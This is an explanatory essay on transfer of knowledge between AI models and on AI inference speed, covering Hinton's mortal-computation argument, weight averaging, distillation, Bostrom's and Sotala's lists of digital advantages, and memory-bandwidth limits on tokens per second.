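# Transfer Learning and Speed as Advantages of Digital Intelligence over Human Cognition

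## The two claims and the terms they rest on

A digital intelligence is a system that stores what it has learned as numbers, so a computer can copy it exactly and run it on other hardware. The large language models behind chatbots are the most familiar kind. Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) will outpace people depend on two properties these systems have because they are software.

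One property is inheritance, meaning that a new AI system can start from what earlier systems learned, while each person has to learn from scratch. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has made this claim widely known. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a new brain starts out helpless, "remembering nothing of what its parents learned in their lifetimes". AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the passage. People pass on knowledge through speech, schools and books, but each pupil still has to learn it. A surgeon's daughter needs as many years of medical school as anyone else.

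The other property is speed. A program carries out the same steps in less time on a faster computer, so an AI system could in principle do a day's thinking in an hour. Nobody knows how to speed up a brain like that.

Both claims are about what software makes possible, but only measurement can establish how far the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 achieve it.

Neither claim is about the quality of thought. A poor translator working at ten times the normal speed still makes the same mistakes, and so does an exact copy of that translator. Bostrom distinguished several forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do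 at all. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar distinction in his essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, where he wrote that the collective advantages of AIs "have nothing to do with raw IQ" and arise because people can copy, distil and merge them. He gave himself only a 25% chance of being roughly right about the firms that would result.

The line between speed and quality is less firm than this suggests. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* pointed out that a person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any computer program, very slowly, and asked whether a quality superintelligence is then anything more than a radically faster one. The commenter has a point in theory, but nobody can finish a calculation that would take a person ten thousand years, so a large enough difference in speed becomes a difference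 in what a mind can achieve. The distinction still matters for modest differences, which are the ones anyone can measure today.

### Weights, training and tokens

Current AI systems are neural networks, made of layers of simple connected units loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection has a strength, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the weights as the numbers that represent these strengths. Training sets the weights. The network makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and adjusts the weights so that the next prediction will be a little better. The weights contain what the network has learned, and because they are numbers in a file, anyone who has the file also has what the network learned.

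A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the model's vocabulary has an ID number, and the model turns a sequence of these numbers into a probability for each token that might come next. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) gives the usual measure of error as the negative logarithm of that probability. Raising the probability from 25% to 50% lowers the error from 1.39 to 0.69. Developers repeat this process over an enormous body of text.

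Inference is the use of the model after training. The model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token from them and adds it to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. An answer therefore comes out one token at a time, which is why people measure a language model's speed in tokens per second. Inference ordinarily doesn't change the weights, so whatever a system works out in one conversation is lost to later ones unless somebody stores it as text or trains a model on it.

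In pre-training, developers train a network on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Fine-tuning continues the network's training on a smaller, more specific dataset, such as radiological images or examples of instructions with good replies. The boundary between the two is partly a convention. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) notes that when a developer trains in three stages, calling the first two pre-training and the last one fine-tuning is a choice.

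### Ways of passing on what a model has learned

The simplest form of inheritance is copying the file of weights. The copy has everything the original learned, without further training.

In transfer learning, a developer trains a network on one task or body of data so that a later task needs less data or less computation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) formally defines it as using knowledge from a source, made up of one or more domains and tasks, to improve performance on a target. Pre-training followed by fine-tuning fits this definition. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) treats it as transfer learning in which the network gains knowledge from a large amount of data during pre-training and reuses it during fine-tuning, so that the later task needs fewer examples. Usage varies, however, and *Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2023) finds that the term has no standard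 technical definition yet.

On any of these definitions, transfer learning is narrower than the inheritance claim. Copying a finished model to a second computer is the purest case of inheritance, but it involves no transfer learning because nothing new is learned. People do plenty of transfer learning within their own lives. For example, someone who speaks Spanish will learn Italian faster than someone who speaks only Finnish. But people cannot give their Spanish to a child by copying it. So evidence that a network transfers well between tasks only partly supports the inheritance claim, and evidence that people transfer better would not refute it.

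Distillation passes on knowledge without copying any weights. A student model trains on the outputs of a teacher model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a network that classifies a photograph, assigning a probability of 0.9 to dog, 0.06 to wolf, 0.02 to fox and 0.0001 to cat. A student that learns to reproduce all of these numbers learns much more from the photograph than it would from the label "dog" alone, including that the animal is six hundred times more likely to be a wolf than a cat.

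That is the original, strict sense. The glossary of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that distillation now also covers any training on a stronger model's outputs, even if those outputs are only text. In either sense, the student acquires the teacher's behaviour but not its internal workings. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) says that fine-tuning preserves the base model's internal representations, whereas distillation transfers the mapping from inputs to outputs and the internals differ. A student can therefore match its teacher on the examples it was trained on and still behave differently on other inputs.

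Instances of one model can also share updates. Each instance trains on different data, then the developer averages the resulting weight changes and applies the average to every instance, so they all benefit from data that only one of them processed.

### Serial speed, parallel copies and throughput

The speed claim needs more care than it usually gets, because "ten times faster" can describe two quite different arrangements. Suppose that a hundred letters need translating and that each takes an ordinary translator an hour. One translator who works at ten times normal speed finishes in ten hours. Ten translators at normal speed, with ten letters each, also finish in ten hours. Their total throughput, meaning the amount of work done per hour, is the same, and a client who wants only the finished pile has no reason to prefer either. (A client in a hurry for one particular letter does: the fast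 translator can deliver it in six minutes, and the team needs an hour.)

If the job is instead a calculation of a hundred steps, each of which takes a team member an hour and needs the result of the step before, the fast worker again finishes in ten hours. The team of ten takes a hundred hours, because only one person can work at a time. Serial speed, the rate at which one instance carries out steps that must follow one another, helps with both jobs. Parallel copies, many instances working at the same time, help only if the work can be divided.

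Most real work lies between these extremes, and a formula from computer science known as Amdahl's law covers the range. If a fraction *f* of a job can be divided among *n* workers and the rest cannot, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

With ten workers and a job that is 90% divisible, the speedup is about 5.3. With a million workers, it is still just under 10, because the indivisible tenth takes as long as before. A single worker at ten times normal speed finishes the job ten times faster, whatever the value of *f*.

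Parallel copies are therefore often a poor substitute for speed when there is one fixed job to finish. *Superintelligence 5* adds that a group must also spend effort on communication among its members. But people with more workers tend to take on more work. The computer scientist John Gustafson observed in 1988 that in practice the divisible part of a problem grows as data is added, while the serial part stays constant. The team of ten could run ten of the hundred-step calculations side by side and have ten answers after a hundred hours, the same time the fast worker would need to do them in turn. Adding copies still would not produce the first answer any sooner, which matters when the next decision depends on it.

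Some writers call running a mind faster "temporal scaling". The label is convenient but not standard, and searches for it mostly turn up other subjects. In machine learning, *Temporal Scaling Law for Large Language Models* (2024) uses it for how a model's error changes during training. Neuroscientists use it for patterns of brain activity that stretch or compress in time. *Control Principles of Neural Dynamics Revealed by the Neurobiology of Timing* describes an experiment in which monkeys learned to produce an interval of 800 or 1,500 milliseconds depending on the colour of a cue. Neurons in the frontal cortex went through the same sequence of states for both intervals, but at different speeds. This resembles the speed claim, though on a very modest scale.

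Speed is more likely to be confused with inference-time scaling, or test-time scaling, in which developers give a model more computation for each answer, for example by letting it write out a long chain of reasoning first. This usually improves the answer but delays it, whereas faster hardware produces the same answer sooner. Developers can also use the added speed for longer reasoning, so that users get better answers in the same time as before.

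### Three lists of advantages

Both claims predate the systems they are now applied to. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveyed the ways a mind running on a computer might outdo a human one. It covered both human-level AI and uploads, which are hypothetical software copies of human minds. Two years later, Bostrom listed ten advantages, five in hardware and five in software. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level, lists six. None of these works sorts its entries under inheritance and speed, but most of the relevant ones fit easily under one or the other.

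| List | Inheritance | Speed | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala | Copyability; transfer of skills | Serial power | Parallel power and memory; better algorithms; new mental modules; modifiable motivation; perfect co-operation; superior communication; freedom from several kinds of human bias |
| Bostrom, in the AI Impacts reprint | Duplicability; memory sharing | Speed of computational elements; internal communication speed | Number of elements; storage capacity; reliability, lifespan and sensors; editability; goal coordination; new modules, modalities and algorithms |
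| Genewein and colleagues | Lossless replication; high-bandwidth sharing of learning experiences | Input and output speed; internal processing speed | Working memory and memorization; substrate independence |

The inheritance entries have changed little in substance. Sotala contrasted copying a digital mind, which costs only the hardware to run the copy, with raising a person who can do productive work, which takes two or three decades. He put the cost of the first 18 years in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of one program synchronizing their databases, so that each would know everything any of them had learned in the previous hour.

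All three works place much the same condition on transferring anything less than a whole mind. Sotala expected minds to trade skills only to the extent that skills come in separable modules. Bostrom thought that direct memory transfer would require standardized formats and would not work between just any two machines. Genewein and colleagues limit the sharing of raw updates to instances of the same kind. The strong version of the claim therefore applies to identical copies, and it weakens as the two systems become less alike.

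Bostrom's entries on speed are based on the gap between neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, and processors, which run at billions of cycles a second. Sotala was more cautious about the benefit of such a gap. He noted that computing power was already growing mainly through more processors working in parallel, and that a mind that could not divide its work might gain much less speed than the difference in raw speed. Genewein and colleagues make the same distinction between depth (faster sequential computation) and breadth (more parallel computation), and count both as ways to speed up a system's internal processing.

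The 2026 list is the shortest because it keeps only the advantages that grow with more computing power. It drops Sotala's human biases and Bostrom's goal coordination, and adds properties that existing systems already show to some degree. Input and output have their own entry because language models can take in several books within seconds, and the models have also memorized large parts of the internet. Sharing experience now includes a concrete mechanism, averaging weight updates, and a caution that was missing from Bostrom's discussion of a billion copies, which is that watching a record of another agent's actions can be insufficient for learning to make decisions oneself. Substrate independence, the ability to move a system from one computer to another, supports both claims because it lets the knowledge outlast the machine and move to a faster one. Genewein and colleagues also mention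 drawbacks of being digital, chiefly that analog computation, which brains are thought to rely on, could in principle use less energy.

Hinton and others argue that machines inherit knowledge in a way that people cannot. A separate argument is that machines can think much faster than people because processors are faster than neurons. Critics reply to the first argument that human learning has advantages of its own, and to the second that slow steps outside the machine limit overall speed. Sotala allowed for the latter possibility when he named the time needed to build new computers as a bottleneck. The disagreement is over how much knowledge actually passes from one model to the next, how much faster AI systems finish real work, and how the two advantages together affect forecasts of technological change.

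## The case that machines inherit knowledge and people cannot

For most of his career, Hinton expected AI systems to become smarter as engineers made them more like the brain. He changed his mind when he realized that identical copies of a digital system can pool what they learn, an ability he calls "this thing that's much better than our brains" (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*). In May 2023, days after announcing that he was leaving Google, he told a conference that whenever one copy of a model learns something, all the others know it. By contrast, he said, teaching another person quantum mechanics is "a long, painful process" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

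His argument explains both why people are stuck with the painful process and why copies of a model can avoid it.

### Mortal computation

A computer program does not depend on the particular machine that runs it. Two laptops that run the same program on the same input get the same result, because every transistor settles reliably on a 0 or a 1. That reliability requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton says people originally accepted these requirements because they wanted to tell computers exactly what to do. A machine that learns what to do might not need the same precision. Engineers could build cheap analog circuits that differ slightly and let each one learn settings that suit it.

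An analog circuit represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltages. It can multiply two numbers by applying a voltage across a material with a given conductance, and the resulting flow of charge is the product. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton: Living with Alien Beings* (2026), a summary of Hinton's lecture at Queen's University in Canada, puts the saving at roughly 256 times fewer single-bit operations per multiplication.

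Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for computing in which the settings one analog circuit learns are useless on any other, so its knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. He thinks brains work this way. In a podcast interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), he said that seeing every connection strength in the interviewer's brain would not help him, because his own neurons work slightly differently and have different connections. The weights of a digital network work on any hardware that executes the same instructions, so even if every machine running the network is destroyed, someone can load the stored weights onto new machines years later. Hinton calls such networks immortal, but they last only if someone keeps a copy of the weights and has a machine that can run them.

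Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton: AI and Our Future* (2026), which summarizes a lecture in Hobart, Australia, lists low energy consumption and ease of fabrication as the advantages of mortal analog hardware. Brains grow, whereas advanced chips need extremely precise factories. But this hardware has a second disadvantage besides mortality. Digital networks learn by backpropagation, which traces an error backwards through the network to find out how each weight contributed to it. This requires an accurate model of what every part of the network does, which an analog circuit full of unknown quirks lacks. Hinton considers backpropagation far better at large scale than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware. So part of the superiority he claims for digital systems comes from how they learn, and would remain even if nobody ever copied one.

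### Teaching as imitation

Mortal knowledge can still pass to another machine through distillation, in which the new machine learns to mimic the old one's outputs. Hinton sees human education as a slow form of distillation. In the podcast, he said that when a teacher produces a sentence, the listener's brain adjusts its connections so that it becomes more likely to produce the same words. On his account, most of the learning comes from surprise. Someone who hears "fish and chips" learns almost nothing from the last word, but "fish and cucumber" would make them wonder. He called this model simplistic but roughly right, and added that nobody knows how a real brain determines which connections to strengthen.

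Information theory measures surprise in bits. A word that a listener expects with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits. A word expected with 99% confidence carries about 0.01 bits, and a word with one chance in a thousand carries about 10. In the Queen's lecture, Hinton puts the average at about 6 bits per word, the same as a choice among 64 equally likely words. At that rate, a sentence of 16 or 17 words carries about 100 bits, the figure he usually quotes.

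A student model can get much more than this from each word, because its teacher model supplies a probability for every possible next token, about 32,000 in Hinton's example. The probabilities of the wrong answers carry information too, as with the photograph of a dog that might have been a wolf. At one byte each, 32,000 probabilities take up 256,000 bits, more than 40,000 times the 6 bits in a spoken word. The useful gain must be far smaller, because most of the probabilities are close to zero and add very little information. Still, no human teacher could list even the ten most likely alternatives to each word of a lecture.

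Hinton's description of teaching therefore implies that people inherit some knowledge through teachers and books. When a person dies, the knowledge they never managed to express is lost, along with the trained network that allowed them to use it.

### How copies average their weight changes

Identical digital networks can directly pool what they learn, so they do not need to imitate each other.

1. All the copies start with the same weights. Suppose that there are two copies, and that one particular weight stands at 0.50 in both.
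2. Each copy processes different data, and backpropagation works out how to change its weights. For this weight, copy A's data call for a change of +0.04 and copy B's for a change of −0.01.
3. The copies exchange these numbers, and the software takes the average: (0.04 − 0.01) / 2 = +0.015.
4. Both copies move the weight to 0.515. Once the software has done the same for every other weight, the copies are identical again and can start on new data.

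Hinton sometimes describes averaging the weights and sometimes averaging the changes. Both give the same result when the starting weights are the same, since the average of 0.54 and 0.49 is also 0.515. He called the procedure "very democratic" in the excerpt in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

It may seem odd that averaging two lessons should preserve both of them, when the average of a French dictionary and a German one would be gibberish. The reason it works lies in how training computes the changes. In the simplest training method, each copy measures its error *E* on its own data and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces this error fastest. With *N* copies, a step size η and shared weights *w*, the average change is

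(1/*N*) Σ (−η ∇*E*ᵢ(*w*)) = −η ∇ [(1/*N*) Σ *E*ᵢ(*w*)].

The right-hand side is the step a single network would take if it processed all the data at once (assuming each copy gets an equal share), so the averaged update reduces the error on the combined data. The equation holds only if every copy computes its change from the same *w*. If the copies train separately for a long time before they average, their weights diverge and the averaged update is no longer guaranteed to reduce the error. How well merging works after that has to be tested by experiment.

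The equation also implies that a single network could learn everything the copies learn by processing the same data alone. The copies save time, since one copy would need about 2,500 years to process what 10,000 copies process in three months. In the Queen's lecture, Hinton compares them to a thousand new students who each take a different course and share weights as they go, so that after a few years they all know the content of every course.

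This is how he explains why chatbots have thousands of times more knowledge than any one person, even though he estimates that GPT-5 has only about 1% as many connections as a human brain. The summary of his June 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol is more careful, describing weight sharing as "one reason" for the difference. That seems right, since the amount of text also matters, as does a learning procedure that can use it.

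Averaging also dilutes what each copy learns. Copy A's data implied a change of 0.04, but only half of that went into the result. If one copy among 10,000 encounters an unusual fact and the other copies' data don't affect the weight in question, the change shrinks from 0.04 to 0.000004. Such a fact has to appear in many copies' data, or appear many times, before it has much effect. Hinton's remark that all the copies know whatever one of them learns therefore overstates the effect of a single round of averaging. It also applies only to training, since deployed models do not ordinarily learn from use.

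### Eighty seconds against 1,600 years

Hinton usually supports the argument by comparing bandwidth. In the podcast, he said that a sentence contains about 100 bits, that people in conversation share 10 bits a second if they are lucky, and that copies of a model share trillions of bits a second. He concluded that the copies are billions of times better at sharing information.

The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. A trillion weights at one byte each make 8 trillion bits. A 100-gigabit network link, which carries 100 billion bits a second, can send them in 80 seconds. Hinton counts more loosely and treats a trillion connections as something like a trillion bits, which the same link could send in 10 seconds. (His "trillions of bits a second" would take at least ten such links for every trillion.)

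A person speaking one 100-bit sentence every five seconds would need ten billion sentences, or about 1,600 years without a pause, to speak a trillion bits. The full 8 trillion bits would take nearly 13,000 years.

The pace of one sentence every five seconds is only an assumption, but linguists have measured how fast speech carries information. Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, found that languages convey similar amounts of information per second, about 39 bits on average. According to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, an account of the same research by CNRS, the French national research agency, the 17 languages studied range from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, and speakers of languages with less information in each syllable produce more syllables per second. At 39 bits a second, a language with 5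 bits per syllable would be spoken at about eight syllables a second, and one with 8 bits at about five.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time to send a trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-gigabit link | 100 billion | 10 seconds |
| Speech, as measured by Coupé and colleagues | 39 | about 800 years |
| One 100-bit sentence every five seconds | 20 | about 1,600 years |
| Speech, on Hinton's estimate | 10 | about 3,200 years |

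Measured speech thus carries about four times as much information as Hinton estimates. The two figures probably measure different things. CNRS describes the measurement in terms of guessing the next syllable, whereas Hinton is interested in how much each word surprises a listener who is following the meaning. Such a listener can predict much of what is said, so Hinton's lower figure may be a fair estimate of what is new to them. The choice of figure hardly affects the conclusion, because a single 100-gigabit link is about 2.6 billion times faster than speech at the measured rate and 10 billion times faster at Hinton's.

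Hinton's own multiple has varied by more than that. He put it in the billions in the podcast but in the millions in the Bristol lecture the same month. In Hobart he compared a billion shared bits with a 100-bit sentence, which gives a multiple of ten million. With a trillion shared bits, the same comparison would give ten billion. These figures illustrate a very large gap and are not measurements of it.

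Eighty seconds is also slow for training, though fast compared with conversation, because copies that average their changes after every step must exchange them many times. In a training run with 100,000 such exchanges, transmission alone would take about three months, so data centres use many fast links in parallel.

### Bits sent and knowledge gained

The comparison is weak because it measures the size of messages, not how much the receiver learns from them. If an engineer copies a file of weights to a machine that already has the same file, 8 trillion bits cross the link and the machine learns nothing. The weight changes from one small batch of text take up as much space as the changes from a whole library, because both contain one number per weight. A short sentence can also be very useful to someone who knows enough to use it. Hearing "the bridge is closed" may save a driver two hours,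 but only because the driver already knows the region's roads.

Estimates of human memory depend heavily on what is counted. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about one billion bits, less than a cheap smartphone. A person could recite that much in about 19 months at 20 bits a second, or in ten months at the measured rate of 39. Hinton, however, says the brain has 100 trillion connections. If each connection counts as one bit, as in his loose reckoning for AI models, the total is 100,000 times larger than Bostrom's figure and would take far longer than recorded history to recite. Neither total is obviously right, because the smaller may miss most of what a skilled person can do, such as a violinist's technique, which no one could dictate at any speed, and the larger includes a lot of wiring unrelated to anything worth teaching.

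People wrote most of the text that developers have used for pre-training, so the models took in that knowledge through the same narrow channel of words that Hinton finds limiting in people. The models read far more text than a person can, because thousands of copies read different parts at the same time. The wide channel between the copies distributes what each has learned, but it cannot add anything that was missing from all of their data.

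Human communication is still slow, but machines' billionfold advantage in bandwidth could come with a much smaller advantage in knowledge passed on. The size of that advantage cannot be calculated from the speed of a network link.

### Siblings, successors and common formats

Bostrom's version of the argument separates two abilities that Hinton tends to present together. Duplicability means software can be copied exactly and quickly, as many times as the available hardware allows. Memory sharing means digital minds could acquire new memories and skills by swapping data files, while people need long training and mentorship.

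Any system that consists of a file and a program to run it can be duplicated. Sharing memories is harder because the receiver has to be able to interpret what the sender has stored, which is why Bostrom made a standardized format a condition. His example of a digital mind that would lack such a format is the whole-brain emulation, or upload. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom did not expect the first generation of emulations to be able to swap high-level mental content easily. This is probably because emulations of two different people would inherit the mismatched wiring of the two brains. Each emulation could be copied as easily as any other file, but the two would still have to use language to teach each other a subject such as quantum mechanics.

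Any digital system can be copied, but two digital systems can share knowledge only if they represent things in the same way. Today's copies do, because they are the same network. Hinton makes this condition explicit when he speaks of "exactly the same" model on different hardware.

The bandwidth figures are limited evidence about inheritance because they describe an exchange between copies of one model that train together. The claim that a new AI system starts from what earlier systems learned is about successive generations, and a successor often has a different number of weights or a different internal structure. The weights of the two networks then don't correspond, so they can't be averaged, and the developer may have to use distillation or train from the original data. Distillation between models is a much richer form of teaching than a lecture, but it is still imitation of outputs,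 the method that Hinton says mortal machines are limited to. If the structure stays the same, the developer can continue training the old weights, and the new model inherits everything the old one had except what the further training overwrites. Experiments are needed to measure how much knowledge each method transfers.

### Training paid for once

Duplicability also supports the economic argument behind Sotala's comparison of copying a digital mind with raising a person. That argument requires only that a developer pay for training once, so it does not depend on averaging or a common format.

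If training costs *F* and running one copy costs *c*, then *n* copies cost *F*/*n* + *c* each. If a person costs *e* to raise and educate and earns a wage of *w*, each worker costs *e* + *w* however many there are. If training cost $1 billion, an invented figure, and *e* were $250,000, close to the top of Sotala's range for the first 18 years of an American childhood, the training cost per copy would equal *e* at 4,000 copies. At a million copies it would fall to $1,000, while raising a million people would cost $250 billion.

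The saving applies only to *F*. A million copies still need a million times the computing of one, so if *c* is high, a model that is cheap to copy can still be expensive to run. Bostrom's phrase about filling the available hardware points to the same limit, since no more copies can run once all the chips are in use.

Developers also have to keep spending on training, because models go out of date and are replaced with better ones. If the new model continues from the old weights, much of the original training carries over. If it starts from random weights, the developer pays again to teach it what an earlier model had already learned, much as each human generation has to be taught again. But the developer has to train only one model, which can then be copied, while millions of people each have to learn separately.

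Copies are also less useful in one respect than the same number of separately trained workers, because they all have the same gaps in their knowledge. In a hospital with a thousand doctors who trained in different places under different teachers, one may recognize a disease that the others have never seen. A thousand copies of one model with the same information would probably all miss it. Bostrom, however, counts uniformity as an advantage, because a "copy clan" with a common goal would avoid the quarrels and divided purposes of human organizations.

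## The case that machines think in faster time

Copying a model gives its owner more workers, but on the same hardware each copy thinks only as fast as the original. The argument that machines will also think faster starts from the speed of their parts. In a passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom says a processor running at 2 billion cycles a second is ten million times faster than a neuron firing 200 times a second. Signals also travel faster in a machine. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres a second.

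Bostrom used signal speed to show how large a mind could be. If any two parts must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, they can be at most 60 centimetres apart in a biological brain. Under the same limit, an electronic brain with optical links could be about the size of a dwarf planet.

The firing rate limits how many steps a brain can take one after another. Bostrom estimates that anything a brain does in under a second, such as recognizing a face, cannot involve much more than a hundred sequential steps. The brain manages this because huge numbers of neurons work at every step, but that doesn't help with a calculation of a billion steps in which each step needs the previous result. At 200 steps a second, the calculation would take 58 days. A processor that completes one step per cycle would finish it in half a second. The machine is ten million times faster on problems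 like this, and people have used computers for them for decades.

### What one step of thought costs

But in most thinking, a single useful step can take billions of simple operations. A language model needs about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition, to produce one token, so a model with 49 billion active weights needs about 98 billion operations. A processor core that did one operation per cycle at 2 GHz would take 49 seconds to produce each token. A person could speak about 120 words in that time, so the core would be much slower than a person despite the ten-million-fold advantage.

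AI chips avoid this by doing many operations at once, which is also how the brain compensates for slow neurons. NVIDIA's B200, a widely used AI chip, can do about 4.5 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, so the arithmetic for one token takes about 22 microseconds.

Uploads could need much more computing power. Sotala cites an estimate that running one in real time would most likely take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations a second, or roughly 200 to 2 billion B200s. An upload with fewer chips than it needs would think more slowly than the person it was copied from. An AI that does not imitate the brain might need far less, and one estimate that Sotala cites is only 10¹¹ operations a second. Because these estimates differ by a factor of up to 100 trillion, nobody can calculate how fast a digital mind would think from the speed of its hardware, so it is more useful to look at systems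 that already exist.

### The memory limit

If arithmetic were the only constraint, a chip that needs 22 microseconds per token could write 46,000 tokens a second. In practice, memory is far more restrictive. The weights of a large model do not fit on the part of an ordinary AI chip that does the computing, so the chip has to read them from separate memory for every token. It cannot simply start on the next token early, because the next token depends on the one before. For a single sequence of text, therefore,

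tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token.

Suppose a model has 49 billion active weights, stored at one byte each, and the memory delivers 10 terabytes a second. Each token requires reading 49 gigabytes, which takes 4.9 milliseconds, so the model can write at most about 200 tokens a second. The arithmetic takes less than half a percent of those 4.9 milliseconds.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights, called the active weights, for each token. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion per token. If it had to read all of them for each token, reading at 10 terabytes a second would limit it to about six tokens a second.

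Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI*, give a fuller version of the limit:

time per token ≥ max { (*W* + *K*) / *M*, 2*NB* / *F* }.

*W* is the size of the weights in bytes, *M* is the memory bandwidth, *N* is the number of weights, *B* is the number of sequences the chip processes together, and *F* is the number of operations it can do per second. *K* is the size of the cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens so that the system does not have to recompute them. By this formula, an NVIDIA H100 running a 70-billion-weight Llama model at one byte per weight can produce at most 48 tokens a second. At 128,000 tokens of context, the cache has grown to about 20 gigabytes and the limit falls to 37, so a model writes more slowly as it works through a long task.

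Because memory bandwidth is the constraint, faster arithmetic doesn't speed up a single sequence. In a calculation in *MLSYSIM* (2026) for a smaller Llama model, 10% more bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8%, while 10% faster arithmetic made no difference. Storing each weight in fewer bits also helps. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that a 70-billion-weight model on a B200 can write at most 57 tokens a second with 16-bit weights and 229 with 4-bit weights. That fourfold gain is about the same as the increase in bandwidth over two generations of NVIDIA chips.

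Measured speeds are lower than these limits. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models of 7 to 8 billion weights on a single sequence. NVIDIA's L4 chip achieved about 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the much faster H100 achieved only 27%, so moving to a faster chip raises speed by less than the specifications suggest.

Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's chips grew 80-fold (for 64-bit numbers), but their memory bandwidth grew only 17-fold, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). The total computing power of the world's AI chips can therefore grow much faster than the speed at which any one instance of a model thinks.

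### Batching, guessing ahead and special chips

Since the arithmetic units are mostly idle, operators let several users share each reading of the weights. The chip reads a weight once and applies it to, say, 50 different conversations before moving on to the next weight. This is called batching. In *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), one session of a 7-billion-weight model on an older A100 chip tops out near 145 tokens a second, while the arithmetic units could handle something like 10,000. Batching closes much of this gap. (It saves less in a mixture of experts, because different conversations use different experts and the chip has to read more weights in total.)

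Batching provides parallel copies, but it doesn't make any of the 50 conversations faster. Beyond a certain point it slows each one down, because a larger batch takes longer to process, so the operator has to choose between more copies and faster ones. *Human-Less LLM Serving* gives 50 to 100 milliseconds per token, or 10 to 20 tokens a second, as the usual target for interactive services. That is comfortable for a human reader, but an AI agent that has to finish writing its reasoning before it can act would benefit from a faster rate.

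Guessing ahead, or speculative decoding, does raise serial speed. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, for which the chip reads the large model's weights only once. The system keeps the guesses up to the first one that the large model rejects, and replaces that one with a token from the large model. If there are four guesses and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, the average number of tokens per pass is

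1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4.

The limit of 200 tokens a second in the earlier example then rises to almost 700, before accounting for the time spent on guessing. The gain is largest for predictable text, such as routine computer code, and smallest where the next word is hard to predict.

Some specialized chips increase bandwidth by keeping the weights in memory on the chip, but that memory has limited capacity. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes how Groq, a chip designer, spreads a model across many chips and plans every cycle in advance. Patel and Singh cite a Groq installation that generates about 300 tokens a second per user with a 70-billion-weight Llama model, roughly ten times as fast as an H100, but it takes 576 chips in about nine racks. Cerebras makes one chip from an entire silicon wafer. According to Ali and colleagues,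 the version announced in August 2026 has a bandwidth of 43.2 petabytes a second, which is 5,400 times that of a B200.

Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens a second for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. That is about 12 times the June 2026 median of 358 across services, far less than 5,400 times. Amdahl's law applies here too. Once reading the weights takes almost no time, other delays take up most of the total, probably including the time needed to run the model's layers in order and move results between them.

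### Tokens per second in 2026

Adults read silently at roughly 240 words a minute, speak at about 150 and type at about 45, though people differ a lot. English text has about four tokens for every three words, so these rates come to 5.3, 3.3 and 1 token a second. The table compares them with measured speeds for AI systems. The figures for services come from MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026), a leaderboard that copies medians from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, and from *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. Ali and colleagues collected the figures for Cerebras hardware.

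| Person or system | Tokens per second | Multiple of reading speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 1 | 0.2 | round figure |
| Speaking | 3.3 | 0.6 | round figure |
| Silent reading | 5.3 | 1 | round figure |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 78 | 15 | *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* |
| Grok 4.3 | 212 | 40 | MEO Advisors |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 222 | 42 | MEO Advisors |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | about 1,000 | 190 | Ali and colleagues (independent measurement) |
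| Mercury 2 | 1,075 | 200 | MEO Advisors |
| GPT-OSS-120B on Cerebras | over 4,400 | over 800 | Ali and colleagues (Cerebras's own figure) |

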